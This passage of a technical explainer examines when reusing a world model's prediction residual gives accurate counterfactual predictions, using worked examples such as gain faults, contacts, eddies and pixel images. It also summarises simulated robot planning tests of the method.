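Someone who knew the fault was a pure gain fault could multiply the residual by u′/u. The vehicle that went 6 metres on a command of 10 has a residual of −1. For a command of 20 the rescaled rule gives 14 − 2 = 12 metres, and for −10 it gives −7 + 1 = −6, both correct. Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku suggest rescaling as future work, but it would be wrong for an offset and unreliable after a very small command, when the residual contains little information about the fault.

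### Contacts

In Push-T, a small disturbance can determine whether the pusher touches the block. Suppose the block is 5 cm away, and the pusher travels either 1 cm more or 1 cm less than commanded, with equal probability. When commanded to move 8 cm, it travels 9 cm or 7 cm and pushes the block 4 cm or 2 cm, an average of 3 cm. When commanded to move 2 cm, it never reaches the block.

If the command was 8 cm and the block moved 2 cm, residual reuse estimates its movement under the shorter command as 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 cm. This estimate implies that the block would have moved towards a pusher that never touched it, whereas the ordinary prediction of no movement is exactly right.

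The researchers measured this using exact averages from the simulator. For the block's two velocities and its rate of rotation, ρ was 1.49, 1.89 and 1.80. Residual reuse scored 5.6%, −15.5% and −44.4% on these, while the oracle without the outcome scored 36.4%, 38.8% and 19.9%. For the pusher's position, ρ was 0, so the rule can be exact for one object in a scene and harmful for another.

Effects also don't add when a motor reaches its limit, but the resulting error can be small. For a pendulum whose motor gradually saturated, ρ stayed near 0.06. As with the gain fault, shortening the step didn't reduce ρ.

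### Damping faults

Damping resists a joint's motion in proportion to its speed, so a damping fault acts through a force of its own. The paper's proof that shorter steps make residual reuse more accurate therefore covers it, and on the pendulum ρ did fall with the square of the step's duration. But when the researchers varied the joint damping in HandReach and Ball-in-Cup by up to 90% in either direction, ρ was between 0.74 and 1.08.

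This happens because part of the joint's speed comes from the command. A joint that starts at rest meets no resistance until the command moves it, so the resistance is proportional to the command, much as in a gain fault. A joint that is already moving also meets resistance that is the same for every command. As the step gets shorter, this shared part makes up most of the resistance and ρ falls, but a step of a few hundredths of a second was not short enough in these environments.

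Residual reuse could make little difference because the fault had a small effect. The oracle without the outcome already scored 80–94%, and residual reuse with exact averages changed that score by between −0.6 and +2.8 points.

### Currents that vary from place to place

In a uniform current, reusing the residual gives the boat's exact position, but real water has eddies, so different headings take the boat through different currents. To measure the effect, the researchers simulated currents made of a steady flow and three waves, with wavelengths between L and 2L boat lengths. The boat moves one boat length per step. They varied L while keeping the eddies' speed fixed, trained a separate predictor for each L on 128,000 episodes, and tested it on 1,000 new events with 16 alternative headings each.

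The last two columns give each method's squared position error as a multiple of the error of the oracle without the outcome:

| Shortest wavelength L (boat lengths) | ρ | Residual reuse, learned | Predictor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000002 | 0.131 | 1.115 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.141 | 1.119 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.168 | 1.109 |
| 5 | 0.082 | 0.229 | 1.132 |
| 2.5 | 0.263 | 0.383 | 1.145 |
| 1.25 | 0.487 | 0.640 | 1.168 |

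The rule assumes that the current would have pushed the boat equally on either heading, so its error comes from the difference in current between the two paths. For large eddies of size L, this difference is proportional to 1/L and its square to 1/L², so making the eddies ten times smaller makes ρ about a hundred times larger. This growth slows once the eddies are nearly as small as the boat's move. The rule's accuracy declines gradually, and even with the smallest eddies the correction was better than none. Learning added a nearly constant 0.12 to 0.15 to the relative error.

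Changes in the current over time hardly affected ρ. The researchers let the waves drift by up to 3 radians per step, nearly half a cycle, and ρ stayed between 0.020 and 0.022. The boat would have met the changing current at the same moments on any heading, so the change affects all headings almost equally.

### Folded coordinates and raw pixels

The rule can suit an event in one coordinate but not in another. For the underwater vehicle BlueROV2, ρ is 0 for the sine of the pitch angle and 1.67 for its cosine. The cosine is the same whether the nose points 20 degrees up or 20 degrees down, which is why the paper calls it a *folded* coordinate.

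Suppose a command tilts the vehicle 10 degrees up, and a disturbance adds or subtracts 10 degrees with equal probability. The pitch is then 20 or 0 degrees, with cosines of 0.94 and 1, which average 0.97. A command to tilt 10 degrees down gives 0 or −20 degrees, so the average cosine is the same. If the first command led to 20 degrees, the disturbance was upwards, and the second command would have left the vehicle level, with a cosine of 1. Residual reuse predicts 0.94 + 0.97 − 0.97 = 0.94, which is twice as far from the truth as the average of 0.97. For a vehicle that never turns upside down, correcting the sine and calculating the cosine from the result avoids this error.

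Raw pixels fail for a different reason, which a picture consisting of a single row of pixels can illustrate. The boat lights up one pixel. Under heading A the current puts it at pixel 3 or 5, and under heading B at pixel 13 or 15. After heading A the boat is at 5, so heading B would have put it at 15. The average picture has half a boat at each possible position, and the correction adds and subtracts brightness:

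| Pixel | 3 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed picture, heading A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average picture, heading A | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Average picture, heading B | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Residual reuse (observed + B − A) | −½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| True picture, heading B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The result contains a dark spot, a leftover of the old boat and two faint copies of the new one. Its squared error is 1, compared with ½ for the average picture, so ρ is 2. With full images of the boat in a uniform current, the researchers measured a ρ of 2.13 and described a similar dark imprint and blurred copy. When they shortened the step to a twentieth of its length, ρ remained between 1.74 and 2.18 because the boat still moved more than a pixel.

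The features from MAE don't add much better, with a ρ of 1.92 when every feature counts equally. Yet correcting them before reading out the boat's position gave a squared error only 0.31 times the oracle's. Correcting after the readout gave 0.002 times the oracle's error, and correcting the pixels before the encoder and readout gave 5.86 times.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how a readout can succeed even when the effects of the action and the disturbance don't add in every feature. An encoder turns a position x into two features, x and Kx², where K is a large number. If the effects add in x, residual reuse gets the first feature exactly right and the second badly wrong, so a readout that uses only the first is still exact. This may be roughly what happens with MAE, although the paper doesn't establish it. A world model that predicts pixels would need to extract compact quantities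 like x before it could reuse its errors.

### Training an encoder so that effects add

Readouts need labelled data, so features that add without a readout would be useful. Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku leave this problem open, but related work describes when an encoder recovers physical variables without labels.

The May theorem on JEPAs comes from Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar features to two related views, such as neighbouring video frames, while keeping the overall distribution of features Gaussian. The theorem assumes that the physical variables z are independent and Gaussian and change between views according to

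z′ = rz + √(1 − r²) η,

where r is a correlation between 0 and 1 and η is fresh Gaussian noise. A feature that is linear in z keeps a correlation of r between the views. A quadratic component keeps only r², a cubic one r³, and so on. Since r is below 1, any nonlinearity makes the two views less alike. The best encoder is therefore linear, and the requirement on the distribution leaves only a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables, steady statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee this result.

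Klindt and colleagues don't discuss residual reuse, but their result suggests that correcting features would need no labelled readout. If the features are a rotation of the physical variables, an action and a disturbance that add in the physical variables also add in the features, and ρ would be the same in both because rotation preserves squared distances. However, Klindt and colleagues leave transitions that depend on actions to future work, and recovery was poor when their data came from a controller pursuing a goal. A rotation also wouldn't help with a gain fault or a contact, because neither adds to the action in the physical variables.

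In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) prove that a further step can remove the rotation as well, separating the individual variables up to order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities and their effects don't cancel. This separation isn't needed for additivity, but it could help in a scene like Push-T, where one could correct the pusher's variables without changing the block's.

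*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) adds actions to the theory and shows that sufficiently varied actions let a JEPA recover each variable separately. However, the JEPA may recover an unknown invertible function of each variable instead of the variable itself, and such a function can destroy additivity. One example is the square of the boat's distance from the shore, used earlier to compare the two versions of the correction.

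The practical model that Liu and colleagues train also learns how widely outcomes vary under each action. That suggests rescaling the residual by the ratio of the two spreads, though they don't propose it. For the worn motors, this would correctly give 12 metres for the command of 20. For the command of −10, it would give −8 instead of −6, because a spread is never negative and so can't reflect a reversal in the fault's effect.

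One can also build additivity into a model from the start. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) treats each intervention as a fixed shift of hidden variables. It proves that the data determine the hidden variables and the shifts up to a rotation, if the interventions are diverse enough, the number of hidden variables is known and some technical conditions hold.

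Assuming that effects add does not make them add within an event. A network trained on separate outcomes could learn to make the spread under each action look like a shifted copy of the others, but the mirrored world would also pass that test. This is presumably why Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku propose training an encoder for additivity in simulation or on paired trials, where the same disturbance occurs under two actions.

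### Detecting failure in advance

Ordinary accuracy does not reveal a gain fault. In HandReach, the predictor alone scored slightly better with the gain fault than with the offset, while the corrected score fell by nearly 100 points. Tech Times reports a related problem from stable-worldmodel, a set of shared tests for world models. When conditions changed, prediction errors for successful plans overlapped heavily with those for failed plans.

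Logs can still reveal some failures through the spread of outcomes. If s(a) is the standard deviation of the outcomes under action a from a given starting point, then

ρ ≥ [s(a′) − s(a)]² / s(a′)².

This holds because an action contrast that never varied would shift every outcome by the same distance and leave the spread unchanged. A second network trained to predict the first network's squared errors can estimate the spreads. The logs must also meet the earlier conditions on coverage and hidden information.

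For the worn motors, the standard deviation is 1.41 metres under a command of 10 and 2.83 under a command of 20. The bound is 0.25, which is also the true value. In the block example, the outcomes vary under the long command but not under the short one, which is another clear warning. But the motors' spread is the same under a command of −10 as under 10, so the bound is 0 although ρ is 4. The bound is also 0 in the cosine example, even though the rule fails there. A stricter bound in the paper compares the whole distributions instead of their spreads, but it is also 0 in these two cases.

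Logs that record one action per event can never rule out that the outcomes under the two actions are unrelated once the starting point is fixed. If they are unrelated, ρ = 1 + s(a)²/s(a′)², which is above 1 whenever the outcome under the actual action varies. Showing that the correction will help therefore requires information from outside the logs.

Paired trials are the most direct way to estimate ρ. An engineer could run two commands from the same start with each of several worn motors and check whether the difference in outcome varies between motors. Raising the command from 10 metres to 20 adds 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 metres, depending on the motor. These differences have a variance of 2, and the outcomes under the larger command have a variance of 8, so ρ is 0.25. A single motor wouldn't be enough, because the variance can't be estimated from one difference.

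A simulator can repeat even a passing gust, but the result depends on how it represents the disturbance. If its designers modelled a worn motor as an offset, it would give a ρ near 0 when the true value is near 2.

The remaining way to foresee failure is to know how the disturbance works. An engineer may know whether it adds a force of its own or scales the command, as ice does to braking. This helps but isn't enough. A damping fault has its own force and can still have a ρ of about 1, while a servo offset acts through the command and causes almost no trouble. Knowing that a force is separate also doesn't establish that a step is short enough. For the boat, an engineer would also need to know how large the eddies are compared with the distance between the places it would reach on different headings, which a survey of the water could show.

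## Whether it leads to better choices of action

Suppose a boat sets out for a mooring, meets an unexpected current and misses. *Hindsight planning* means finding the command that would have reached the goal under that same current. Residual reuse estimates where the boat would have landed on each heading, so a planner can search for the heading whose estimate is closest to the mooring. Residual reuse can't improve the first attempt, because there is no residual yet.

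*Counterfactual World Models* tests such planners in the five environments of its main comparison, using MAE and the smaller DINOv2 as encoders.

### One attempt, then a better command

Each test has four stages:

1. The simulator runs one step with a random command and a hidden actuator offset.
2. It returns to the start of the step and runs a second random command under the same offset. The result becomes the goal, so at least one command reaches it.
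3. The planner receives the goal and the images from the first run, but not the second command. It draws 256 candidate commands, keeps the 32 with predicted outcomes closest to the goal, and draws new candidates around those, for four rounds in all.
4. The simulator replays the event with the best command the planner found.

An attempt succeeds if its root-mean-square error relative to the goal, taken over the scored quantities, ends within 0.2 standard deviations. The table gives success rates in percent, with ranges over the two encoders. The last column gives the typical error in standard deviations, calculated as √(1 − R²) from the R² scores in the prediction tests.

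| Environment | Predictor alone | Oracle without the outcome | Residual reuse | Typical error of residual reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HandReach | 11–13 | 15 | 35–37 | 0.37–0.38 |
| Ball-in-Cup | 9–10 | 15 | 46–60 | 0.24–0.29 |
| FetchReach | 11–12 | 14 | 61–69 | 0.21 |
| Liquid transport | 13–25 | 19 | 62–64 | 0.23–0.25 |
| BlueROV2 (4 times the data) | 18–23 | 23 | 48–50 | 0.34–0.38 |

Another planner, which knew the simulator and the actual disturbance, succeeded every time. The search is therefore adequate, and residual reuse fails mostly because its predictions aren't accurate enough for the tolerance. Even in FetchReach, the typical error is slightly above 0.2. The planners' ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied the tolerance.

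Residual reuse beat the oracle without the outcome by 20 to 55 points. That oracle planned with the true simulator but lacked the one observation that reveals the disturbance. Suppose commands move a boat between −3 and 3 metres along a line, and a current adds 2 metres in either direction with equal probability. The boat takes a command of −1 and ends at 1, and the goal is 3. The residual is 2 metres, so residual reuse chooses a command of 1 and the boat reaches the goal. The oracle has the two possible currents but no information about which one occurred. To minimise the expected squared distance to the goal, it plans for the average current, which is zero, so it chooses a command of 3 and the boat ends at 5.

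The oracle therefore succeeds mainly when the disturbance is close to average. With the paper's distribution of offsets, an offset that adds to the command and accounts for half the variance is close enough to average for the oracle to succeed in about 14% of events. The oracle's success rate was 14–15% in three of the five environments.

A planner could do better than this oracle without using the outcome. In the boat example, planning for the average current misses by 2 metres whichever current occurs, while planning for one of the two currents would succeed about half the time. Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku acknowledge that minimising squared distance doesn't maximise the success rate.

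The simulator produced the goal under the same disturbance, so the goal also contains a clue about the current, which the oracle ignores. A goal of 3 metres requires the positive current, because the negative current would require a command of 5, which is beyond the boat's limit. If the boat had seven equally likely commands, from −3 to 3 in whole metres, the goal would reveal the current in four events out of seven. The paper doesn't measure how much a planner could gain from this clue. A real mooring stays in the same place whatever the current, so the clue comes from the design of the test. The comparison with the predictor alone, where the gain is 23 to 58 points, is fairer because both planners ignore the clue and use the same network.

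### Repeating the event

The researchers also tested the planners on the same event up to three times. The first attempt used the predictor alone. Before each further attempt, the simulator was reset to the same start with the same disturbance, and residual reuse added the residual from the previous attempt. Residual reuse succeeded in 41–80% of second attempts and 51–97% of third attempts. The predictor alone stayed at 9–24% because it doesn't use the results of earlier attempts.

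A simple case shows why the third attempt improves on the second. If the model predicts that each unit of command moves the boat k metres, residual reuse chooses

new command = old command + (goal − outcome) / k.

If the model predicts that a unit of command moves the boat k metres, but it actually moves the boat K metres, each attempt multiplies the miss by 1 − K/k. With k = 0.8 and K = 1, a first miss of 3 metres becomes 0.75 metres on the other side of the goal, then 0.19 metres on the original side. The model's error matters less each time because the command changes less.

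This formula is also a basic form of iterative learning control. The paper's version works from images and allows a command's effect to vary with the starting point and the command's size. The researchers say that their planner corrects a retried event as iterative learning control does, but they didn't compare it with such a controller. In these environments the scored quantities respond almost in proportion to the command, so a conventional controller given the readout's positions and a simple linear model might have done about as well.

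Retrying should also work with some faults that scale the command. The worn motors described earlier, for example, deliver 70% of each command on average, so the planner first commands 17.1 metres to travel 12. If a motor delivers only 60%, the vehicle covers 10.3 metres. The planner then raises the command to 19.6, and the vehicle covers 11.8 metres. Reusing the residual works here because the second command is close to the first and in the same direction. The planning tests used only offsets, so they provide no direct evidence about worn motors.

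Some of the gain from retrying comes from correcting the model's own errors. When the researchers removed the disturbance, the predictor alone succeeded in 33–65% of third attempts, compared with 58–99% for residual reuse. Without the disturbance, the residual consisted only of model error, which changes little when the robot tries a similar command from the same start.

### Continuing from the new position

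A robot usually has to continue from wherever its last command left it. In the *replanning* test, the planner chose three commands in a row, and success depended on the position after the third. The test could not include liquid transport because its simulated episodes end too early. The table gives success rates in percent for a *persistent* fault, which stayed the same throughout the episode. The last two columns give the change in percentage points from adding the previous residual, first with *fresh* disturbances, drawn anew at each step, and then with no disturbances.

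| Environment | Persistent fault, predictor alone | Persistent fault, residual reuse | Fresh disturbances, change | No disturbance, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HandReach | 4–6 | 11–18 | −2 to +1 | −12 to −4 |
| Ball-in-Cup | 6–9 | 20–22 | 0 | −15 to −13 |
| FetchReach | 11–12 | 40–51 | −4 to −2 | −15 to −6 |
| BlueROV2 | 24–25 | 47–50 | +1 to +6 | −14 to −13 |

The correction helps if the last residual predicts the next error. Suppose the two have the same variance v, an average of zero and a correlation of c. Without the correction, the expected squared error of the next prediction is v. Subtracting the last residual from the next error leaves

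2v(1 − c).

The correction therefore reduces the error only if c is above ½. Under a persistent offset, c can be close to 1, because the same fault pushes the robot off course each time. The researchers plotted residuals against later errors for BlueROV2 and found that the residual predicted the next error under a persistent fault but not under fresh disturbances. Residual reuse also succeeded almost as often for large persistent faults as for small ones, while the predictor alone did much worse as the fault grew.

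With fresh disturbances, c is about 0, so the formula implies that the correction doubles the squared error. The success rate changed little at the chosen tolerance, partly because the predictor alone succeeded in only 6–12% of episodes. At looser tolerances, the correction lowered the success rate.

Without a disturbance, the correction lowered success by 4 to 15 points, although two of the eight differences could be due to chance. The residual was again only model error, but the robot had moved and needed a different command, so the old error predicted the new one poorly. The same problem probably limits the gains under a persistent fault, where the residual combines the fault with model error.

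An engineer could check for this in advance by estimating c from ordinary logs that keep consecutive steps together, at least for commands like those in the logs. Logs are enough because both errors in the formula come from actions that someone took. The paper's planner always adds the whole residual, but it could instead add only c times the residual, which would leave an error of v(1 − c²), never more than v.

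The replanning results show that the idea behind offset-free control can work with a model learned from images, but the paper does not compare its method with an offset-free controller. The predictor also received only one image at a time, so it could not use earlier steps to detect a persistent fault.

### The uses proposed to the press

According to Head Topics, Balestriero named three likely uses: having a robot retry an action after a surprise, adapting to persistent faults such as a miscalibrated motor, and helping people understand failures. The paper tests only the first two, both in simulation.

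The evidence for retrying is strong when the event repeats exactly, which rarely happens outside a simulator. The retry results apply best to a machine that can return to the same position with the same fault or load, such as a factory arm with a miscalibrated servo. Iterative learning control already suits those conditions. If the starting position or the disturbance changes, the replanning results are more relevant, but they are much weaker.

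Adapting to a persistent fault worked in all four environments tested, but success stayed at or below 22% in two of them. Playtech describes this use as identifying the constant effect of a fault instead of treating each surprise as an isolated event. The paper's planner does less than that, because it uses only the latest residual. Averaging residuals over several steps might separate a constant fault from model errors that vary between steps.

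The one-shot test gives some indirect evidence about how well the method explains failures. If an engineer had asked which command would have reached the goal, the answer would have been wrong in 31–65% of events, judged by the 0.2 tolerance. Every goal in the test was reachable, so the results don't show whether the method can recognise when no command would have worked. An engineer might only want to know that, because a robot with no chance of success was unlucky.

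Finding the cause of a failure is even harder. A current, a misaligned rudder and an inaccurate model can all produce the same residual, so the engineer can't tell from it what to repair.

### Decisions with delayed consequences

All these tests choose one command at a time, and the longest has three steps, but many failures have earlier causes. A skipper may want to know whether turning ten steps earlier would have avoided a collision. The boat would then have taken a different route, so the residuals recorded at later steps come from places it would not have visited. Reusing them would add a new error at each step. Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku leave such chains of counterfactuals to future work.

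Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku mention *credit assignment* as one possible application. This is the problem of working out how much an action contributed to a later result, and it is central to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Suppose turning left earns 1 point more than turning right, but luck adds or subtracts 10 points, so the agent needs many trials to notice the difference. If it could subtract the reward that the other turn would have earned with the same luck, the luck would cancel out. That reward doesn't depend on the turn the agent took, so subtracting it needn't bias what the agent learns.

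*Look Back* (Ranganath, 2026) develops this idea for sequences of actions. Unlike residual reuse, its method trains counterfactual models to predict how an observed sequence would have changed under other actions. Ranganath proves that, under certain conditions, the resulting learning signal is unbiased and less noisy. In settings where the environment was harder to predict than the effects of actions, these models were easier to learn than ordinary world models and led to better decisions.
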